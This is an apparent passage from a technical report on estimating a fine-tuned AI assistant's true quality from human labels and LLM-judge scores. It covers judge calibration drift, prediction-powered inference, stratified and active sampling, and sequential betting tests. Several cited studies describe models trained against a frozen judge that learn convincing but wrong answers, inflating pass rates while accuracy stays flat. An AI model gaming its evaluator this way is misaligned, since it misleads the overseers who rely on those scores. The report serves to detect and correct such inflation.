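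Dividing by the sum of the weights fixes this case but allows a more dangerous one. Suppose the fine-tuned model nearly always gives long, confident answers that don't work, and the reference model almost never does. If all the sampled answers from the reference model are short and acceptable, the reweighted estimate is 100%. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct such an example, where the estimate is almost always exactly 1 even though the true average is close to 0.

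A common check is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative. In large samples, it is the number of labels divided by $1+\chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of divergence. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that $1+\chi^2$ is at least exp(KL) and can be far larger. At a KL of 5 nats, the company's 2,000 old labels are therefore about as informative as at most 13 equally weighted ones.

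Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They compared five configurations: Llama 3.3 70B as the base, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, and a model set up to give unhelpful answers. GPT-5 supplied the gold "oracle" labels, and a much cheaper model served as the judge.

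Reweighting the base model's answers to evaluate the last three gave effective sample sizes below 1%. Even changing only the system prompt, and not the network's weights, reduced 4,961 answers to an effective sample of about 30. The estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Smoothing the answers' weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the rankings were still correct only 47% of the time. Smoothing makes the weights more equal but doesn't add answers that the base model never gave.

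Unreliable probabilities also caused part of the failure. The copy with a different seed should have had an effective sample size of 100%, but it had 26%. The paper doesn't establish how much each problem contributed. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly. Since new answers cost little, the company has no good reason to reweight old ones.

### Why the judge's error rates change

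Reusing only the judge's calibration is risky, because fine-tuning can change the judge's error rate even when the judge is frozen. The judge gives any particular answer the same verdict as before, but its error rate is an average over many answers, and fine-tuning changes which answers the model produces.

Fine-tuning can raise the share of bad answers that a judge approves, even if the judge's verdict on any given answer stays the same. Suppose the judge approved 95% of the reference model's good answers and 10% of its bad ones. The 10% is an average over two kinds of bad answer. The judge approves 5% of plainly bad answers and 80% of convincing ones, and one in 15 of the reference model's bad answers was convincing. Training rewards answers that the judge approves, so it removes plainly bad answers faster than convincing ones. If 7 in 15 of the remaining bad answers are convincing, the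 judge now approves 40% of bad answers.

Let 70% of the fine-tuned model's answers be truly good. The judge approves

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 78.5\%$$

of them. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates turns this into

$$\frac{0.785 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10} = 80.6\%,$$

nearly 11 points too high. With 10,000 judge scores and well-measured old rates, the standard error is only half a point, so the company would confidently ship a model that is 5 points below its threshold of 0.75. Here the correction makes matters worse, since the judge's raw approval rate was closer to the truth.

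PPI with the spring labels would subtract the judge's old average error, which also fails. If 60% of the reference model's answers were good, the judge overstated the share of good answers by 1 point then and overstates it by 8.5 points now. Subtracting the old 1-point error gives 77.5%, which is still above the threshold.

The company could measure the distance between the models and allow for the worst case, but that allowance can be too large to be useful. Tang and colleagues derive one for reward models. The average error on the new answers is at most the root-mean-square error on the old ones times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. This multiplier is at least $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/2)$, which is about 12 for a KL divergence of 5 nats. A judge that was wrong on only 1% of the old answers has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, so the allowance is more than 1, which is no help in bounding an average already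 known to lie between 0 and 1.

Experiments with exploited judges show shifts of roughly the size in the example, and some larger ones. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy against the answer key stayed near 20%. The judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones at the start, and 91% of wrong ones by the end. Putting the original error rates and the final pass rate into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimated accuracy of 92%.

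Rewarding exact matches with the answer key produced no such inflation, which points to the judge's reward as the cause. Switching judges didn't solve the problem. A Llama judge that had played no part in training accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after, and a Gemma judge's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%.

Zhou's setting was extreme because the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. A judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was 9 points. For an assistant that fails on 10% of questions, the raw judge score can be at most 10 points too high, though a Rogan-Gladen correction that uses outdated error rates can increase the error.

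Wang's experiments covered 12 pairings of a model and a frozen judge, also on school mathematics. During training, the share of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers that a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 27% to 86%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, it rose from 16% to 47%. The stronger judge was harder to exploit, but its old calibration was still badly out of date. No pairing gained more than 4 points in accuracy on held-out problems. With correct answers as the reward, the larger of the two trained models gained 5 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judge doesn't fully explain the stagnation.

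High accuracy before training doesn't protect a judge from being exploited. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that models exploited one judge more often than the less accurate model it was built from. They argue that a judge's flaw matters when the model being trained already produces answers that trigger it, because training can only reinforce what the model sometimes does. A calibration study that measures only the judge would not show whether the model produces such answers.

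### One calibration for two models

An outdated calibration is even riskier when the company compares models. Suppose fine-tuning lowered the share of good answers from 72% to 70%. The spring error rates are right for the reference model, so using them gives the correct estimate of 72%. Using them for the fine-tuned model gives 80.6%. The company would announce a gain of nearly 9 points even though the share of good answers fell by 2 points.

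Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. The study used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. When both models shared one set of judge error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind with the first judge and 22 points behind with the second, and both 95% intervals lay entirely below zero. The raw judge scores already put Gemma about 12 points behind, so sharing the calibration made the error 2.2 times as large with the first judge and 1.6 times as large with the second.

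Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler summarises a judge by $J$, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. One judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Any difference between a judge's error rates on the two models' answers is divided by $J$ in the comparison, so a weak judge magnifies its effect.

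Gemma and Qwen are unrelated models, not one model before and after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model usually resembles its reference more than Gemma resembles Qwen, which should make reuse easier. But Gemma had not been trained to score well with these judges, as a fine-tuned model may be, and such training could make reuse harder.

PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly found Gemma ahead, but its estimates of the lead, 13 to 15 points, were too high, and three of its four intervals missed the true difference. These errors seem to count against PPI++, which this report has relied on, but one unlucky sample could explain all four results because they probably share many of the same labelled questions. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals kept close to their stated 95% coverage. Fiedler advises doubting every estimate when the judge is this poor.

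### Auditing the old calibration

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing an old calibration on each new model before trusting it. For each answer in a small labelled sample, the *residual* is the gold label minus the score the old calibration predicts. If the average residual over the new model's answers is zero, the old calibration gives the right average for that model.

The old Rogan-Gladen correction amounts to giving each approved answer a score of (1 − 0.10)/0.85 = 1.06 and each rejected answer −0.10/0.85 = −0.12. On the fine-tuned model this gives:

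| Answer | Share of answers | Gold label | Corrected judge score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, approved | 66.5% | 1 | 1.06 | −0.06 |
| Good, rejected | 3.5% | 1 | −0.12 | +1.12 |
| Bad, approved | 12.0% | 0 | 1.06 | −1.06 |
| Bad, rejected | 18.0% | 0 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

The average residual is −0.106, which is the entire bias, and the standard deviation is 0.41. If the error rates had stayed the same, the average residual would be zero regardless of the share of good answers.

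To run the audit, the company first writes down the smallest shift it cares about. It then draws a random sample of the fine-tuned model's answers to fresh questions, has raters mark them blind, and tests whether the average residual is below zero. To detect a shift of size Δ when residuals have standard deviation σ, it needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

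labels. For a one-sided test at 5%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of noticing a shift that is really there, $z_\beta$ is 1.282. With σ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.1, that makes 137 labels. A two-sided test takes 168. Detecting a shift of 5 points takes about 550 labels, and a shift of 2 points about 3,400.

In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the calibration learned on the base model passed this audit for the copy, the changed prompt and the larger model. It failed for the unhelpful model, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That failure was easy to detect because the answers were bad on purpose and no one had trained the model against the judge. A smaller test, in which GPT-4o-mini judged its own solutions to code problems, is closer to the company's worry. The average residual there was −0.065, and the audit detected that too.

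The recommended audit uses 50 to 200 audit labels per model. With σ = 0.4, 50 labels give 90% power only for shifts of 17 points or more, and 200 labels give it for shifts of about 8 or more. If the real shift is 5 points, an audit with 137 labels misses it 57% of the time. So a passed audit means only that the company didn't find a shift. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, for example, the judges' $J$ did not differ significantly between the two models, but the shared calibration put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The models were really within half a point of each other.

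Putting a confidence bound on the shift is safer than treating the audit as pass or fail. If the average residual is −0.03 with a standard error of 0.034, the shift could plausibly be as bad as −0.086, and the company should lower its claim by that much. This adjustment uses the fresh labels to correct the judge, as PPI does, so the old calibration contributes very little. In the example, the standard error from 137 labels is 3.5 points for the average residual and 3.9 points for the true reward estimated from the labels alone. Any extra precision from the old calibration comes from assuming that the shift is zero, which the audit can't confirm.

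An average can also hide shifts that cancel out. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The Llama model trained with that judge then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions outside its training set. Its overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal this. Landesberg and Narayan accept that passing their audit is necessary but not sufficient, and suggest separate audits for subgroups, each of which needs its own labels.

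Some companies will prefer to repair the judge, for example by removing its preference for long answers, and then check the repaired judge against the old labels. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no score computed on a fixed set of old answers can show whether a repair removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even for someone who knows the true reward. In their experiment, a penalty on length made a model's answers shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Testing the trained model's own answers reveals such a change if the test also measures biases other than the one the repair targeted.

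### Fresh labels after exploitation

PPI with fresh labels doesn't need any of these assumptions. Its correction is the judge's average error on a random sample of the fine-tuned model's answers, so if training has made the judge 8.5 points too generous, the correction is 8.5 points on average. The usual conditions still apply, including enough labels for the normal approximation. (Training may also have taught the model what human raters approve of, and fresh labels from the same raters can't correct that.)

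Exploitation reduces how much the judge's scores add to the human labels. With 70% good answers and the spring error rates, the squared correlation between judge and raters would be 0.72, and 200 labels combined with a very large pool of judge scores would give about the same precision as 700 labels alone. If the judge approves 40% of bad answers, the squared correlation falls to 0.38, and the same 200 labels are equivalent to about 320. In Zhou's experiment it falls below 0.01, so the judge adds practically nothing. As $J$ approaches zero, the best PPI++ weight also approaches zero, and Fiedler points out that the estimate then falls back on the average of the human labels. Plain PPI would do worse than the labels alone on Zhou's final model.

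The company can still use the old spring labels to fix a weight in advance. The best weight computed from them is 0.86, while the best weight for the exploited judge is 0.68. With the outdated weight, the 200 fresh labels are worth about 310, only slightly below the 320 they would be worth with the best one.

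## Spending a fixed labelling budget

The company must pay for fresh labels on the fine-tuned model's own answers, but it can decide how to spend the money. Suppose it is planning its next certificate and has a table from the last one of 200 answers that both the raters and the judge marked. The table shows roughly how often the raters and the judge disagree, and where.

### More answers or more ratings per answer

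Because raters sometimes disagree, it is tempting to have several people mark each answer. Let $V_o$ be the variance between answers in the share of raters who would accept them, and $V_r$ the average variance between raters marking the same answer. With $m$ answers and $k$ ratings of each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{V_o}{m} + \frac{V_r}{mk}.$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for several answers to one question, so for a fixed number of ratings, it is again best to rate each answer once. On a hard task where raters accept about half of the answers, with $V_o$ = 0.15 and $V_r$ = 0.10, the standard error is 0.020 for 600 answers rated once, 0.026 for 300 rated twice and 0.030 for 200 rated three times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also reports that, in real ratings, studies that rated each document once gave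 more stable rankings than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

The calculation changes when each answer has a fixed cost. Let $c_o$ be the cost of preparing an answer and $c_r$ the cost of one rating. The best number of ratings per answer is then about

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_o}{c_r}\cdot\frac{V_r}{V_o}}.$$

With the variances above, getting a second rating of each answer lowers the standard error for a fixed budget if preparing an answer costs more than three times as much as rating it once. For example, if reproducing each customer's fault on a test machine costs $30 and each rating of the outcome costs $2, three ratings per answer are best, and the standard error is about 9% lower than with one rating per answer on the same budget.

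Repeated ratings are also the only way to measure disagreement, but a few are enough. If the company spends its 600 ratings on 550 answers, with a random 50 rated twice, the standard error rises only from 0.0204 to 0.0211.

The best split between items and ratings per item can be different for other statistics. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgements. More items with fewer ratings each worked better when the comparison counted wins. When it used the mean absolute error between a model's scores and people's, more ratings per item worked better, probably because noise in an item's ratings inflates the error on that item and doesn't cancel out across items.

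The formula also assumes that rating errors are independent, which fails if three people do all the rating and one of them is strict. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking raters' behaviour across items increased the budget needed for a significant result. On one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100. The company should therefore spread its single ratings over many raters.

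### Sampling within groups

A simple random sample can by chance contain too many good answers. *Stratified sampling* reduces this problem by dividing the pool into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number of answers at random from each. The judge's verdicts are a convenient way to form the groups. In the pool of 10,000 answers, the judge approved 93.5% and rejected 6.5%, so a proportional split of 200 labels covers 187 approved answers and 13 rejected ones. The estimate weights each group's average label by the group's share $w_h$ of the pool.

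Based on the earlier table, raters accept about 95% of the approved answers and 21% of the rejected ones. The standard error is then 0.0165, compared with 0.021 for a simple random sample of labels. PPI++ reached about the same precision because a pass/fail judge gives every answer in a group the same score, so the scores add no information beyond the grouping. Using the groups also means the company no longer has to estimate a weight λ.

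Graded judge scores still vary within a group. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, therefore apply PPI++ inside each group, with a separate weight for each:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{strat}} = \sum_h w_h\Big[\bar G_h + \lambda_h\big(\bar J_{\text{pool},h} - \bar J_{\text{labelled},h}\big)\Big].$$

This method was tested on 2,727 machine-written summaries that had both human ratings and judge scores. Most of the human ratings were hidden, and the sampling was repeated 1,000 times. When the summaries were split into ten groups by judge score, 300 human ratings gave an interval about as narrow as 600 ratings did without the judge. The intervals rely on the normal approximation, and the company has to fix the groups before sampling.

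It can also label some groups more heavily than their share. For a total of $n$ labels, the most precise split is *Neyman allocation*,

$$n_h = n\,\frac{w_h\,\sigma_h}{\sum_j w_j\,\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the labels in group $h$ (for stratified PPI, of the label minus $\lambda_h$ times the judge's score). For the company this means 177 approved answers and 23 rejected ones, and it lowers the standard error only from 0.0165 to 0.0162.

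The gain can be much larger, but so can the loss, because nobody knows $\sigma_h$ before labelling. Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's confidence. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 human-labelled answers, by revealing a quarter of the labels. Compared with proportional sampling, the effect of confidence-based quotas on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about its highest-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's quota from 25 labels to five, although people had rejected 23% of the group's answers. Making the judges' probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons.

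This is a particular worry for a fine-tuned model, because training against a similar scorer may have filled the top-scoring group with bad answers that look convincing.

Proportional sampling does not have this weakness, and in experiments by Liu and colleagues it captured most of the benefit of having a judge. On three sets of human preferences, sampling without score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional sampling. With ten groups, even the best fixed linear correction, computed using all the labels, reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten groups, or fewer when labels are scarce, and taking a weighted average of the human labels.

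With 200 labels, fewer groups is probably right, because Merad and colleagues apply their 50-label minimum to each group and the company's rejected group gets only 13. Proportional quotas also keep the exact binomial bound valid for the pool's average, by a theorem Hoeffding proved in 1956. The company can therefore still report that bound, though stratifying won't make it tighter.

### Labelling doubtful answers more often

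*Active sampling* takes the idea of unequal quotas down to single answers. A computer gives answer $i$ a selection probability $s_i$, which is higher where the judge is more likely to be wrong, and then draws at random. Because doubtful answers end up overrepresented, the estimate weights each selected answer by the inverse of its probability. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use

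$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J_i + (G_i - J_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{s_i}\right],$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if raters label the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with a 2% chance of selection counts 50 times when it is selected, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is, provided that every $s_i$ is above zero. With equal probabilities it reduces to plain PPI. Its variance is

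$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_G^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[(G-J)^2\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right)\right]\right),$$

and the best choice makes $s$ proportional to the root-mean-square error one expects from the judge on that answer.

The danger comes from the factor $1/s$. Suppose the judge is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 answers. The company selects each of those with probability 0.1% and each of the 2,000 doubtful ones with probability 9.6%, for about 200 labels in all. The judge is wrong on 6% of answers overall. If only 0.1% of its confident verdicts are wrong, the plan works well. Now suppose 2% of them are wrong, and all of these wrong verdicts approve bad answers.

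| Selection rule | Standard error if 0.1% of confident verdicts are wrong | Standard error if 2% are wrong | Chance that the 95% lower bound is too high if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all answers | 0.017 | 0.017 | about 7% |
| By confidence alone | 0.012 | 0.041 | over 60% |
| Half by confidence, half uniform | 0.011 | 0.015 | about 12% |

There are 160 confident errors, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sent to a rater, so raters see none of them in 85% of samples. In those samples the estimate is 1.6 points too high on average, but the reported standard error is 0.7 points, so the lower bound is usually above the true reward and most of the certificates are wrong. In the remaining samples, a single confident error has a weight of 1,000 and lowers the estimate by 10 points, which makes the estimate right on average across all samples.

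The last row mixes the two rules by averaging their probabilities, which gives 1.05% for confident answers and 5.8% for doubtful ones. No weight can then exceed 100. This prevents the collapse and does almost as well in the good case, although the error rate is still above 5% because the raters see fewer than two confident errors on average. Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing for this reason, and use an equal mixture by default when they select labels one at a time. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026), the best mixture for sampling by uncertainty was typically 75% uniform. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mixture according to how reliable the uncertainty scores are, aiming never to do worse than uniform sampling.

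Reported reductions in labelling depend heavily on the baseline. Zrnic and Candès estimated Americans' approval of Joe Biden's post-election messaging from a Pew survey, using a model that predicted each person's answer from background such as party affiliation. Active sampling needed over 85% fewer labels than using labels alone, but only about 25% fewer than uniform sampling with the same predictions, so most of the reduction came from having a good predictor.

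Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, used GPT-4o's stated confidence to select texts for human labelling. They needed at least 25% fewer human labels on all five tasks. On the two tasks that estimated a share, as a certificate does, 500 labels increased the effective sample size by 30% and 64%, compared with 21% and 61% for uniform sampling with plain PPI. Their method, unlike the uniform one, also tuned the judge's weight, so the small advantage may not come from the selection.

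Active sampling looks even weaker when compared with stratified sampling. Liu and colleagues found that the robust method had a lower error than its own uniform version on 18 of 19 systems, but beat proportional sampling within score groups on only four. It also controls only the expected number of labels, and went over budget in about 48% of runs. In Merad and colleagues' study of risky AI conversations, stratifying by type of application did slightly better than active sampling. A company with 200 labels therefore has little reason to take on the extra risk of active sampling.

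### Answers that staff choose by hand

None of these methods works if staff pick the answers to label by hand. If an employee browses the pool and sends 200 interesting answers to the raters, each answer's chance of selection is unknown, and for many it is zero. The labels can't be weighted correctly, so the guarantee is void, however sensible the choices were. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their method can mislead when researchers don't fully control which texts get labels.

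Staff can still make sure that raters see particular answers. Before any labelling, they might flag 50 alarming answers and have raters label all of them. Those 50 are selected with probability 1, so together they have a weight of 50/10,000 in the estimate. The other 150 labels go to a random sample of the remaining 9,950 answers, and the estimate stays unbiased.

### Dividing the money between raters and judge

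So far the judge's scores have been nearly free. Suppose a rating costs $2 and a judge call one cent. The last certificate then cost about $500, with $400 going to the raters and $100 to the judge. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best split when the judge scores every answer and raters label a random fraction $s$ of them:

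$$s = \sqrt{\frac{c_J}{c_H}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[(G-J)^2]}{\sigma_G^2 - \mathbb{E}[(G-J)^2]}},$$

where $c_J$ and $c_H$ are the costs of a judge score and a human label. For pass/fail marks, the expected squared error is simply the judge's error rate, here 0.06, and $\sigma_G^2$ is 0.09. The formula gives $s$ = 0.10, or one human label for every ten judge scores. With $500, the company should buy about 238 labels and 2,380 judge scores, for a standard error of 0.0163. The old split gave 0.0174, and spending everything on labels would give 0.0190. The company had bought too many judge scores.

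The company can also use the rule to check whether a more accurate judge is worth its price. Suppose a better judge tests each fix on a real machine and errs on 2% of answers, but costs 50 cents a call. The best plan for $500 is about 129 labels and 484 judge scores, with a standard error of 0.0173. The cheaper judge makes three times as many errors but gives a slightly more precise estimate for the same money.

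Under this rule, the whole budget goes to raters once the judge's error rate reaches $c_H/(c_H+c_J)$ times the variance of the labels. For the company's one-cent judge, the threshold is just under 9%. This assumes that the judge's scores get full weight, as in plain PPI. If the weight is tuned, the judge can be worth paying for at higher error rates.

To use the rule, the company needs an estimate of the judge's error rate before it starts. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested two ways to get one. The first begins by labelling 200 answers, which would use up most of this budget. The second uses related data, which for the company could be its last certificate or even the spring labels. Outdated figures make the split less efficient, but they don't bias the reward estimate.

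They measured the win rate of GPT-4 over Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions, using estimates from related data. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the active version of their rule needed about 40% of the budget required with the expensive rater alone. But the expensive rater was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. An off-the-shelf judge will usually predict human opinion less accurately than that smaller model predicted Gemini's verdicts. On question-answering data with human labels, where they used the 200-label start, the gains were smaller, and choosing answers actively was little better than choosing them at random.

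Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger saving, a 14-fold cut in cost when a GPT-5 label is priced at 16 times a judge score. This figure is consistent with a baseline in which GPT-5 labels all of the roughly 24,800 answers from five configurations. They instead bought labels for 5% of the base model's answers and reused the resulting calibration for the other four configurations. A company that already labels only a random sample has made most of this saving, and the rest depends on reusing a calibration that may no longer be accurate after fine-tuning.

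## Testing while labels arrive

Every plan so far fixes the number of labels in advance. That number has to be large enough for an assistant that only just clears the threshold, so the company wastes money if its assistant clears it easily. It can't know which kind it has until it sees the labels, so it would like to read them as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. But the fixed-sample bounds aren't guaranteed to hold if it does that.

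### Stopping at the first good result

Suppose the company wants to certify that more than 80% of answers are acceptable, and the true share is exactly 80%, so any certificate would be false. An ordinary 5% test passes the assistant if the sample average is at least 1.645 standard errors above 80%. If the company runs this test at equally spaced points and stops at the first pass, the bell-curve approximation gives these rates:

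| Number of looks | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 8 | 16% |
| 10 | 17% |

If the company checks after every 50 labels up to 400, it takes eight looks. Each additional look raises the rate by less than 5 points because successive looks share most of their labels, but the rate keeps rising. With no limit on the number of looks, it approaches 100%, since random variation eventually carries the average past any fixed number of standard errors.

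Stopping when an interval looks narrow enough can also make it miss the true value too often. *CELEUS* (2026), which proposes a method of the same name, tests an earlier method called Cer-Eval, which regroups the questions as results come in and stops once its interval reaches a target width. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, partly because it uses the same results to choose the groups and to compute the interval.

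### The betting test

The gambler from the bounds for graded scores offers a way out. The *null hypothesis*, the claim that the company hopes to rule out, is that the true reward is at most $m$ = 0.80. As before, the gambler starts with one unit, and each label $X_i$ multiplies the money by

$$1 + \lambda(X_i - m).$$

With a stake λ of 0.625, an acceptable answer multiplies the money by 1 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 1.125, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The company issues the certificate as soon as the money reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

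The fastest way to pass is with 26 acceptable answers in a row. Each failure cancels the gambler's gains from about six acceptable answers, so with eight failures the gambler needs 73 acceptable answers, or 81 labels in total.

If the null hypothesis is true, the next label never raises the gambler's money on average. Markov's inequality, which gave the fixed-sample betting bound, limits the error only at one moment chosen in advance. The company checks the money after every label, so it needs a bound that holds at all those moments together.

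Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the gambler's chance of *ever* reaching $1/\delta$ units is at most δ. Suppose the gambler stops on first reaching $1/\delta$ units, which is 20 when δ = 0.05, and keeps the money. Stopping can't create an expected profit in a game that has none, so the average holding is still at most 1, however long the game could have lasted. Markov's inequality then gives the bound, which is called Ville's inequality and allows the company to check the results after every label.

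A running quantity like this money is an *e-process*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) defines an e-process as a nonnegative process whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis at any stopping time. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only what has happened so far. Examples include stopping when the money reaches 20, when the budget runs out, or when the manager decides to end the test.

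### Why 82 labels and 109 labels measure different things

Suppose the assistant's true reward is 0.90. The logarithm of the money then grows on average by

$$0.9\ln 1.125 + 0.1\ln 0.5 = 0.0367$$

per label. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.00, so the certificate takes about 82 labels on average. A fixed-sample test with a 90% chance of passing the same assistant needs about 109 labels by the bell-curve approximation.

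The betting test uses 25% fewer labels on average, 82 instead of 109, but its runs vary widely in length. About half finish within 60 labels, and a fifth take more than 109. The betting test also continues until it passes the assistant, whereas the fixed test fails to pass 10% of assistants this good. If the company caps the betting test at 109 labels, it passes the assistant 79% of the time and uses 69 labels on average. To pass it 90% of the time, the company has to be ready to pay for about 150 labels.

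The comparison also assumes that the gambler guessed the right stake. For pass/fail labels and a true reward of $p$, the fastest growth comes from

$$\lambda = \frac{p-m}{m(1-m)},$$

which is 0.625 at $p$ = 0.90 and 0.3125 at $p$ = 0.85. Other stakes give these averages:

| Stake | Factor for an acceptance | Factor for a failure | Average labels if 90% are acceptable | Average labels if 85% are acceptable |
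|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 316 | 693 |
| 0.3125 | 1.0625 | 0.75 | 116 | 358 |
| 0.625 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 82 | money tends to shrink |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 952 | money tends to shrink |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | one failure ends the game | one failure ends the game |

A stake that is too small wastes labels, and one that is too large can fail to certify a true claim. At a true reward of 0.85 and a stake of 0.625, about a quarter of runs never reach 20 units, however many labels the company buys. The error rate still stays below 5% for every stake in the table.

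A company that doesn't know what to expect can split the starting money between two stakes and add up the results. With half a unit on 0.3125 and half on 0.625, the total reaches 20 by the time either stake multiplies its share by 40. That takes at most about 100 labels on average at 90%, and at most about 440 at 85%. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, extend this by averaging over every fraction of a base stake, which they update as labels arrive.

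### Wald's test and planned looks

Abraham Wald developed a closely related test, the *sequential probability ratio test*, for wartime quality control in the 1940s. It compares two exact acceptance rates, here 80% and 90%. After each label, it multiplies a running ratio by the label's probability at 90% divided by its probability at 80%. This factor is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for an acceptance and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for a failure. The running ratio equals the gambler's money at the best stake.

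Wald's test adds a lower limit on the money, at which the company stops without a certificate. If the limit is 0.1, Ville's inequality, applied to the reciprocal of the ratio, implies that the money falls that far at most 10% of the time for an assistant at 90%.

A third option is to schedule a few looks and make each one stricter. With two looks, at 62 and 124 labels, the company can require 1.875 standard errors each time instead of 1.645. Each look then has a 3% false-pass rate and the pair together has 5%. The approximate results for all the designs are:

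| Test | Chance of a certificate at 90% | Average labels at 90% | Average labels at 80% | Most labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 90% | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Two planned looks | 90% | 90 | 122 | 124 |
| Betting, capped at 109 labels | 79% | 69 | 107 | 109 |
| Betting, no cap | 100% | 82 | usually never ends | no limit |
| Wald's test, limits 20 and 0.1 | 93% | 72 | 53 | no limit |

Wald's test is the fairest one in the table to compare with the fixed sample, because both pass a 90% assistant at least nine times in ten. Wald's test saves about a third of the labels on a good assistant and half on one that isn't good enough. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates at these two values of the true reward uses fewer labels on average at either of them. At a true reward of 0.85, between the two, Wald's test averages about 95 labels, and single runs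 can take many more.

Two planned looks save 20 fewer labels than Wald's test, but the maximum number of labels is known in advance and the raters can work in large batches. A company that hires raters by the week may prefer that trade. The limits of 1.875 standard errors rely on the bell curve, so a company that needs a guarantee should use limits from the exact binomial distribution instead.

### From a test to a running bound

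A certificate should state a lower bound $L$ as well as a pass. The company finds this bound as it did for graded scores, by playing the game against every candidate value $m$, except that it can now discard a candidate after any label. Ville's inequality covers all moments together, so the resulting bounds are all correct at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. Statisticians call these bounds a *confidence sequence*. The company may therefore keep the highest $L$ it has seen, even if later labels are worse.

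The betting bound of 0.840 from the 200 pass/fail labels, which used a fixed stake of 0.5, already has this property. It would have been valid if the company had checked after every one of them. With 90% of answers accepted throughout, the same stake gives:

| Labels | Betting bound, valid at every look | Exact binomial bound, valid at one planned look |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
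| 200 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

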